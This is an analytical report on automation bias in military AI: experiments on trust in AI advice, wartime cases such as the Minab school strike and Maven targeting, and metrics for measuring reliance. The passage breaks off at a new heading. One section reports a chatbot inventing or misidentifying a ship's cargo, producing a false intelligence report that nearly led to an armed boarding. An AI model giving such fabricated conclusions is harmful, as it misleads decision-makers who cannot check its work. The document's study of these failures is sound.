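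The Australian trainees each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds through the sight of a simulated remote weapon. They had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and could fire, by clicking the mouse, only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each clip a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. Some clips had right or wrong labels that imitated object-recognition software, and others had no labels.

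The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw for themselves. They also point out that they had warned the trainees that the labels could be inaccurate.

If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that trainees who saw the sharper version of the clips with a rifle or a camera decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when it was a camera, so they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels did not measurably reduce these mistakes, even though the trainees had a lot of room to improve.

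Right and wrong labels were about equally common, so the trainees' apparent under-reliance did not harm their performance on average. Ignoring the labels would have harmed it considerably if the system had been right 95 per cent of the time, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the trainees would still have ignored them.

The study was also too small to establish that labels have no effect. In one group of clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.44 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.39. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.2, which includes no effect, a slightly harmful one and a large benefit. Dobos and colleagues are right to call for more research, but these results are too uncertain to support their statement that the labels had "no real impact".

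Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found nearly the opposite in a simulated drone mission. In their first experiment, 135 participants each made 12 decisions. For each decision, the participant saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

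When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the implied decision to fire or hold fire in 61.9 per cent. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in these cases. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

Participants were selective about when they deferred to the robot. The published rates imply that, when the robot disagreed, they abandoned about 53 per cent of their right answers and about 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They were also less confident in the answers they later reversed (49 on a 100-point scale) than in those they kept (66).

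Whether this was overtrust depends on what the participants could have known. The robot told them that it was fallible, but nobody told them that its answers were guesses, and they never learned whether an answer was right. If they assumed that the robot was about as accurate as they were, both answers would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed, and reversing half the time would be no worse than never reversing. They reversed only slightly more than half the time.

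Participants could hardly have noticed that the robot was guessing. It agreed with them in about six cases out of twelve, and two independent observers who are each right 72 per cent of the time would agree in about seven. Holbrook and colleagues show convincingly that unreliable advice can ruin decisions that people would have made fairly well alone. They make a weaker case that participants trusted the robot more than they had reason to, given the information they had.

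The tasks in this study and the Australian one were too different to support the conclusion that soldiers resist AI and other people obey it. The Australian trainees could keep looking at the stranger on the screen, while Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second. People who can't recheck the evidence have little basis for rejecting a confident second opinion. An analyst who can replay the drone footage is in a position more like the trainees', and a commander who receives only a label and a confidence level has even less to go on than Holbrook's participants.

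### Is it the AI, or any adviser?

People also follow bad advice from other people, so researchers test whether AI has a special influence by comparing it with a human who gives the same advice.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, is the largest such study in a military population, and it found no evidence of automation bias. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially when many civilians might be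 harmed. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

This is important evidence against the assumption that military personnel will approve whatever a machine recommends. Its size and participants make it more relevant to targeting than a survey of the public. But a lower approval rate for AI does not by itself show aversion, meaning that officers reject advice they would have done better to follow. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed strikes, 50 are justified, and officers approve 75 when a human analyst proposes them and 60 when an AI does. The officers are more sceptical of the AI, but they still approve at least ten unjustified strikes on its advice. Researchers need to know which strikes the officers should have approved to tell whether they rely on the AI too much or too little.

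It is also unclear whether the extra detail improved officers' judgment. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations, which would be an improvement. But an explanation that persuades officers to approve bad strikes as well as good ones would also close the gap between the two sources. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations and calls for research on when people rely on AI more or less.

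The source of the advice made almost no difference in the West Point experiment, where cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with a human analyst's. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Robots in the moral loop*, in which 62 US military cadets worked on simulated command tasks for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. At the end, each cadet faced a dilemma with five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and later recommended protecting the civilians at the soldiers' expense.

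After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one changed their answer. These shares are nearly identical, but the groups are so small that the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. Of the 30 who changed their answer, 28 changed it again after the second recommendation, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer.

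Nobody can score these changes as automation bias, because the dilemma has no agreed right answer. Every cadet received advice, so the experiment can't show whether some changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. But the second change suggests that the advice had only a shallow influence on most of them. A staff officer who hears only one recommendation before a deadline would not have opposing advice to make them reconsider.

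### What officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts, about their trust in AI in October 2023. In this conjoint survey, the officers judged hypothetical systems with varying features so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature mattered. They trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, was more precise, remained under some human control, and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

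Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results show that senior officers have discerning opinions about AI, but an officer who says in a survey that people must keep control could still accept an AI's label when given ten seconds to decide. General beliefs about AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in the West Point experiment, although Horowitz and Kahn found a relationship between trust in AI and switching answers in their much larger sample.

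Lushenko (2024) reported in *Trust but verify* that service members overall questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a comparably strong opponent. A commander with such doubts may never put a useful system into service, or may tell staff to ignore it. Experiments that give every participant a recommendation can't detect this kind of under-reliance.

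## What do cases from war show?

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and can withhold the AI's advice from some participants. Neither is possible for a wartime decision, so a disaster involving an AI system may look like automation bias even if it had another cause. Three questions help to determine whether automation bias was involved.

- Was the system's output wrong, or did the system fail to flag something?
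- Was contrary evidence available to the operators?
- Did reliance on the system keep them from using that evidence?

Automation bias explains an incident only if the system's output was wrong, the operators had contrary evidence available, and they ignored it because they trusted the system too much. If the output was right, the mistake arose elsewhere. If the operators had no contrary evidence, deferring to the system may have been reasonable, as it was when cloud hid the aircraft's tail. If they ignored such evidence because of an order or a deadline, they may have judged the system's reliability quite accurately.

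### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their position, speed and altitude. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, only partly supports Kahn and colleagues' view that the crew rejected a correct identification from Aegis.

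The data in Aegis were right. Its recordings show the airliner climbing through about 12,000 feet and transmitting a civilian code shortly before the missiles hit it. But crew members told the captain that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, and one gave its altitude as 7,800 feet. The crew had to work out what the aircraft was from the readings Aegis displayed, because the system had not identified it as an airliner.

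The F-14 identification seems to have started with a mistake in using the equipment. An operator picked up a military code and attributed it to the airliner. Fogarty's team thought the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the shared civilian and military airport that the airliner had just left. The team concluded that crew members then unconsciously fitted what they saw to the attack they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment".

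The captain had less than four minutes to decide, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats, and he relied on what his crew told him. The consoles showed contrary evidence, and one officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial. The case fits confirmation bias better than algorithm aversion, because nobody on the ship received a correct recommendation and rejected it. The displays probably made matters worse, since the large screens the captain watched did not show altitude.

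### A Patriot battery and a British Tornado, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air-defence weapon whose software advises its operators by classifying what the radar detects. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired.

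The British defence ministry's 2004 summary attributed the accident to several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered missiles found worldwide rather than only those Iraq might have. The crew queried the aircraft electronically and got no reply, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had little access to wider information about friendly aircraft. They had about a minute to decide.

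The output was therefore wrong, but the crew had no access to most of the evidence against it, and the missing reply seemed to confirm the classification. However, their training points towards over-reliance. The ministry found that the training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms, and the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators were trained to trust the software.

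That trust was risky because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered hostile missiles. The board counted 41,000 coalition sorties and 60 deployed Patriot units, which gave the batteries millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Suppose the software misclassified only one in 100,000 of a million such observations as an anti-radiation missile, and Iraq fired one real anti-radiation missile. The crews would see ten false alarms and at most one correct one. A crew told only that the software rarely misclassifies aircraft would not know that almost all of the alarms were false.

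Even so, a crew that believes a missile is a minute away has a strong reason to fire. The over-reliance in this case lay mostly in the criteria, the training and the decision to operate the battery without its full communications, and much less in the crew's judgement.

### Lavender in Gaza

Most claims about Lavender, Israel's risk-scoring system, come from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had approved wider use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system about 90 per cent accurate. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

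That check could catch very few errors. The militant groups' fighters were men, so a woman on the list was an obvious mistake, but a man whom the system had wrongly marked would pass. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 entries were wrong, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. There is no public count of how many of them the army attacked.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said in 2024 that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. A December 2024 Washington Post report falls between the two accounts. Its sources said that the rules required human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but that the army had cut the requirement from two pieces to one at the start of the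 war. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops had attacked people without any such intelligence.

The written rule and the 20-second check could both have existed, in different units or at different times. But a quick approval does not show what the analyst believed. Analysts who believed that each name was almost certainly right over-relied on the system. Others may have known that about one name in ten was wrong and approved the list anyway, in which case they did not overestimate it. The published interviews contain signs of both beliefs.

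### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The intended target was apparently a Revolutionary Guard base next door. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). Iranian state media report that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

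The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of 22 September 2026, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The US military had not formally accepted responsibility either, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Cooper had ordered the inquiry and assigned it to an Air Force general from outside the command, who submitted a report in April. Members of Congress demanded the report's release in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

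The public therefore knows about the inquiry through unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. Katrina Manson described the first findings for Bloomberg in June, in an article that ИноСМИ translated into Russian as *Обо всем знали* (2026). CNN reported in July that commanders had ignored warnings about old data, a report summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, a longer Bloomberg investigation added reliance on AI to the causes. The most detailed summary of that investigation is Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter. Its headline overstates the finding, because the officials named AI as one cause among several. Shorter summaries in Chinese (凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, 2026) and Russian (Ведомости's *Bloomberg*,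 2026) agree with it on the main points. All three draw on the same Bloomberg article, so their agreement confirms what Bloomberg published but is not independent evidence of what happened.

The physical changes at the site are much better documented, because anyone can buy the satellite images. The New York Times (2026) and a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) both traced these changes. 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, gives the most detail from CNN's July report about what happened before the war.

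| Date | Event | Account | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound | 袁 | Satellite images |
| By 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrances | The New York Times, The Philadelphia Inquirer | Satellite images |
| 2017–2018 | A play area appears, then bright walls and a football pitch | The Philadelphia Inquirer, Erfan | Satellite images |
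| 2019 | An analyst records the change in a system that has no link to the target database | ИноСМИ | Unnamed officials |
| After 2019 | Staff review the site several times and leave the database as it was | ИноСМИ | Unnamed officials |
| Early 2026 | Staff update mobile and more dangerous targets first | 袁 | Unnamed officials |
| 28 February 2026 | US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Erfan | Bloomberg investigation |

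### How the old record survived

The error began in a database that people maintained largely by hand. The US military built its main target database, MIDB, in the 1980s, and its more automated replacement, MARS, is years late. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both, sent Central Command data on the school building with a code that labelled it a military target, according to people The New York Times interviewed about the preliminary findings. At least two of the systems in which analysts record what they see in images have never been linked to MIDB, so the 2019 note did not reach the people who chose the targets.

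The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old images, which would date them to about 2019. By then the fence had stood for at least two years, and commercial images from 2018 already showed the football pitch. If both reports are correct, the age of the images can't be the whole explanation. The military's images may have been less clear, or staff may have looked at the compound as a whole without examining that building.

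CNN's sources described a more direct failure. Entries for Iranian targets in MIDB and MARS carried a warning that staff had to update them before use, but senior commanders went ahead anyway out of "expediency". Pentagon leaders were pressing for more targets, so analysts prioritized missile launchers and aircraft and left many fixed sites for later. They could hardly have cleared the backlog in the last days before the war. A similar effort to update several thousand North Korean targets, which began in 2017, took more than a year, according to ИноСМИ.

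Commanders could instead have left each fixed site off the list until someone had compared it with a recent image. If each comparison took half an hour, which is a guess, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Even several times that much work would have been possible over a few weeks of planning.

Other safeguards were weak or may have been missing. US doctrine includes optional target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started vetting for these strikes, though a former senior intelligence official considered skipping it on the first day of a campaign unthinkable. Erfan, citing the Bloomberg investigation, adds that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central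 Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

### Did staff rely too much on Maven?

In the Iran war, Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated options for the attack, according to a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied on Maven too heavily. Some had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

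If the officials are right, staff made an omission error by taking the absence of an alert as reassurance, as the medical students in the prescribing experiment did. Maven may not have had a function for giving such alerts at the time, in which case staff were relying on a function that didn't exist rather than one that sometimes fails. Whether it was reasonable to expect alerts depends on what Palantir and the Pentagon had told staff the software could do, which neither has published.

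Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the opposite conclusion in March. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the site was probably on a target list people had compiled over decades. They blamed analysts who missed the changes in the images or failed to add public information about the school to the database. Albergotti suggests that AI probably would not have made this error, since software could have compared old and new images or searched the internet for the school.

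Albergotti's article explains persuasively where the wrong entry came from. The Decoder mentions reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but those reports don't establish that it suggested this one. The article defends how staff used AI less convincingly, because it came out six months before the Bloomberg investigation. Even when a person causes an error, others can still trust software to catch it.

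CNN's account is harder to reconcile with over-reliance on Maven. Commanders who overrode a warning can't have been misled by the absence of one. If anything, they made the opposite error and dismissed a correct computer warning, although a reminder that an entry is old is much simpler than AI advice. The two accounts may concern different people. Commanders may have known that many entries were old, while staff below them assumed that Maven would catch the worst cases. Commanders may also have felt able to override the warnings because they expected Maven to provide a second check. The interviews in the unpublished inquiry may show which explanation is true. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that Central Command has restricted those interviews to a few officers.

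Maven could also have contributed even if nobody trusted it too much. It cut hours of staff work down to minutes, so the military could strike many more targets in a day. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report that put the total at over 3,000 in the first days and warned that the Pentagon had underfunded human review of lethal decisions. Even staff who judged the software's reliability correctly would have had little time for each target. With a slower system, fewer of these strikes would have taken place.

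The target record was wrong, and there was contrary evidence in public images, the analyst's note and the warnings on the database entries. There is some testimony that reliance on Maven kept staff from looking for this evidence. But the pressure for targets, the lack of a link between the databases, and the commanders' decision to go ahead could each explain the strike without that reliance.

### Changes to targeting after Minab

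Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World, which cites Bloomberg for part of its account. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source intelligence and tightened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Maven still can't correct outdated entries in the official databases.

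Erfan treats the new functions as a fix for exactly the gap that investigators found. The functions suggest that Palantir could have built such a check earlier, but they don't establish that its absence caused the strike, because after a disaster organisations tend to repair every weakness they find. Now that Maven flags inconsistencies, staff have more reason to be reassured when it flags none, so it is more important to know how many it misses.

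### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September, citing four people familiar with it. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), military aircraft were already in the air, and two of the four said armed personnel were preparing to board.

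An analyst at Special Operations Command had used AI twice. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes the steps.

1. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached a wrong conclusion about the cargo.
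3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot and that it had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

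This is the most plausible example of automation bias among the wartime cases. According to the sources, the output was wrong, and officials discovered this quickly when they examined the underlying intelligence, so the contrary evidence was probably available to the analyst too. The analyst also had a specific reason to be careful, since a claim about nuclear weapons parts could lead to an armed boarding.

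Some of the facts that would confirm automation bias here are missing. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the chatbot made up its conclusion, while Ynet and Schuler say only that it misidentified the material. An analyst who accepts an invented item without opening the manifest has failed to check. But many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses, so an analyst who does read the manifest may lack the expertise to dispute a mistaken view of what a listed item is for. It would also help to know how much time the analyst had and whether the chatbot's answer indicated any uncertainty.

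The commanders, by contrast, had a document in the usual format, which Schuler notes apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product. Commanders routinely act on such reports without repeating the analysis. If they couldn't see from the document that a chatbot had produced the central claim, they had no particular reason to discount it. The second use of AI may have seemed harmless because it changed only the format, but it removed the signs that might have prompted questions.

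The error was found before anyone boarded the ship, which shows that human review can work. But reviewers are likely to double-check a plan to board a Chinese vessel because the stakes are so high, and a similar mistake about an Iranian warehouse might not get the same scrutiny. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no common standard for catching them.

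### Early use of Maven in Syria and Somalia

Harm from AI-assisted targeting may have begun years before these cases. In the Airwars investigation *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which today's software grew. The programme's first algorithms detected people and vehicles in drone footage. Drawing on Manson's book about the programme, Shabibi says they arrived in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

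A 2019 strike shows how hard it is to assign blame. During the US raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and badly wounded a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

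Maven correctly detected a vehicle in this case. If the men were civilians, the error was concluding that the vehicle was a threat. The alert may still have influenced that conclusion by drawing attention to the vehicle during a raid. But establishing automation bias would require knowing what the commander saw of the vehicle's behaviour and how much weight he gave to the alert.

Shabibi compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival, and reports that harm increased and that there is no evidence AI reduced it. The second finding is useful because supporters of military AI often promise greater precision. But timing alone doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. Information about which strikes used Maven's algorithms is still classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes with and without AI.

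Other things changed at about the same time. President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. US Africa Command declared 35 strikes there in 2017 and 63 in 2019. If each strike had carried the same risk to civilians in both years, harm would still have risen by 80 per cent. Dividing the harm by the number of strikes would only partly correct for this, because Maven may have led to some of the additional strikes by helping the military find more targets.

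Even a well-supported link between Maven and civilian deaths would not show that automation bias caused them. Operators could have trusted correct labels too much, which would be automation bias, but the algorithms could instead have mislabelled people, or commanders could have used the additional information to strike in more dangerous places.

### Why most cases can't settle the cause

To blame automation bias for a decision, an investigator has to know what the same people would have done without the system, or with a more accurate view of it. A single disaster offers very little evidence about that, because careful and careless staff make much the same mistakes under heavy pressure. As a hypothetical example, suppose that staff who trust the software too much let 90 per cent of wrong targets through, and that staff who judge it accurately but have no time to check let 80 per cent through.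 If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, learning that one wrong target got through raises the probability of over-trust from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent.

Testimony could separate the explanations better, but the witnesses often have something at stake. A supplier has a commercial reason to blame the data, and officers may prefer to blame the software or the superiors who set the pace. Even honest witnesses can easily forget how ordinary a building's entry looked on the day once they know that the building was a school. The cases with published official inquiries, the Vincennes and the Tornado, are more than 20 years old and involve neither language models nor target lists on the scale of Maven's.

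The public also learns mainly about decisions that went badly wrong. It rarely hears about targets that operators removed after doubting the software, or about the far larger number of recommendations that were right. So we can't tell from the publicly known cases how often operators defer to bad advice.

Under-reliance is even less visible. If a commander dismisses a correct alert about a missile launcher and the launcher later fires, the public will hear about the attack but probably not the alert. If staff refuse to use a tool that would have spotted a playground, the strike that follows looks like an ordinary intelligence failure. Minab may partly be such a case, since Albergotti's sources thought image-comparison software could have caught the changes but did not know whether anyone had asked for it.

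## How can reliance be measured from the decisions people make?

Measuring reliance requires knowing what an operator would have decided without the system's recommendation, which the wartime cases rarely reveal. Agreement alone does not show that the system influenced the operator. An analyst who approves 95 of 100 recommendations may have copied those 95, or may have studied the evidence and reached the same answers independently.

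How often people agree with software can differ greatly from how much it influences them, as a court experiment shows. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Software recommended cash bail or release without a deposit in every case, but the judge saw the recommendation in only about half of the cases, chosen at random.

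| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Required cash bail when the software recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Required cash bail when the software recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Required cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with the software three-quarters of the time when shown its recommendations, and almost as often without seeing them. The recommendations therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 10. The overall share of cash bail hardly changed, because the software made it more likely in some cases and less likely in others. For the same reason, a military that compared only the number of strikes its staff approved with and without a system could miss the system's influence on which strikes they approved.

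### Two designs that isolate influence

The court experiment used a with-or-without design, which randomly assigns people to work with or without the aid. This design lets people work as they normally would, and it can detect omission errors. Suppose operators without a filter find 80 of 100 hidden launchers, while similar operators whose filter has missed all 100 find only 50. Relying on the filter has led the second group to miss 30 more launchers. However, the design measures only average effects, so it can't show which decisions the system changed.

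In a before-and-after design, people give an answer, receive advice and then give a final answer, so researchers can see each change. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used a first answer. But people sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again, so a control group should reconsider without advice. The aircraft experiments by Horowitz and Kahn and by Kahn and colleagues included rounds without advice, but participants could not revise their answers in those rounds, so the results can't show how many people would have changed their answers without advice.

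### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an operator puts the probability of an attack at 0.30, the system advises 0.90, and the operator settles on 0.75. The operator has moved 0.45 of the 0.60 between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. It matches the final estimate only by coincidence. A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the operator adopted it completely.

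The weight does not show whether the move was justified. If the system's estimate was well calibrated, started from even odds and relied on evidence the operator had not seen, it should multiply the operator's odds by nine, from 3:7 to 27:7, which is a probability of about 0.79. In that case, the operator gave the advice slightly too little weight. If the system relied on the same intercepted call that the operator had already read, a much smaller move would have been right.

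Even a weight above 1 can be reasonable. An operator who starts at 0.70 and receives independent advice of 0.90 should, on the same assumptions, end at about 0.95, because two pieces of evidence point the same way. This gives a weight of 1.27, which many researchers would reduce to 1 before averaging.

Such choices can change a study's conclusion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants revised forecasts after advice from one of three sources. One calculation of the weight they gave the advice dropped rounds in which the advice was close to the first forecast, limited each weight to between 0 and 1, and averaged the results by participant. The other fitted a single weight to all rounds, which gave more influence to rounds with a large gap between the first forecast and the advice.

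| Source of advice | Average of individual weights | Single fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Participants relied most on the human expert by the first calculation and most on the enterprise AI by the second. Both rankings are uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for the expert's fitted weight is 0.37 to 0.71.

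### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Many military judgements are a choice between two labels, such as friendly or hostile. For such choices, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that use only the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice.

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person accepts right advice after starting with a wrong answer.
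- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person keeps a right answer after receiving wrong advice.

If an operator's initial decision is wrong and the system's advice is right in 100 cases, and the operator accepts the advice in 70 of them, relative AI reliance is 0.70. If the initial decision is right and the advice is wrong in 40 cases, and the operator rejects the advice in 30 of them, relative self-reliance is 0.75. The operator relied too little on the system in the 30 cases where they rejected right advice, and too much in the 10 where they accepted wrong advice.

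An older method, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of the 22 studies they examined, counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already given that answer before seeing the advice. The newer measures avoid this mistake, but they miss the effect of confirming an analyst's wrong first guess, which may lead the analyst to stop looking for evidence that would have corrected it.

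Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations from the AI, relative AI reliance was about 0.30 and relative self-reliance about 0.72, so participants accepted about 30 per cent of the right advice and 28 per cent of the wrong advice. They seem to have been reluctant to change any answer and almost unable to tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues, however, interpreted the self-reliance figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

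### Separating skill from willingness

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong and the general willingness to accept advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to disagreements between a person and an AI. The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice the person accepts. The two measures are

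d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means that the person tends to reject advice, and a negative c that the person tends to accept it.

In the table, operator A is the one from the example above, and operator B discriminates equally well but accepts advice more readily. Each faces 140 disagreements with the system.

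| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 70% | 90% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 25% | 53% |
| d′ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| c | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Right final answers if the system is right in 100 cases | 100 | 109 |
| Right final answers if the system is right in 40 cases | 103 | 83 |

Operator B accepts twice as much wrong advice as Operator A but still performs better when the system is usually right. Counting only commission errors would wrongly rank Operator B lower.

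How harmful each kind of mistake is also matters. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for how strong the evidence of an error should be before a person acts on it. Suppose 95 of 100 recommendations are right. If accepting a wrong recommendation is as harmful as rejecting a right one, an operator should overrule the system only on evidence that is at least 19 times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. If accepting a wrong recommendation is 19 times as harmful, any evidence that is more likely when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right is enough.

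Berger and colleagues found substantial under-reliance in ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on non-military tasks, such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted them, people accepted right advice 34 per cent of the time and resisted wrong advice 80 per cent of the time. By the formulas above, d′ is about 0.4 and c about 0.6, so they were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to switch. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with them in about 34, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People ended up right in roughly 17 or 18 of these disagreements, but would have been right in about 21 if they had always deferred to the AI.

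Researchers can use the same theory to measure how much evidence people need before they report that something is there. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Groups with and without AI recommendations were about equally accurate, but people who received recommendations reported a theme on less evidence, a shift Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias". An intelligence analyst with the same shift would report more launchers that weren't there and miss fewer real ones, while the overall error rate stayed the same. However, people without AI were very cautious about reporting a theme, so needing less evidence could be an improvement where misses have serious consequences.

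### Comparing operators with an ideal decision-maker

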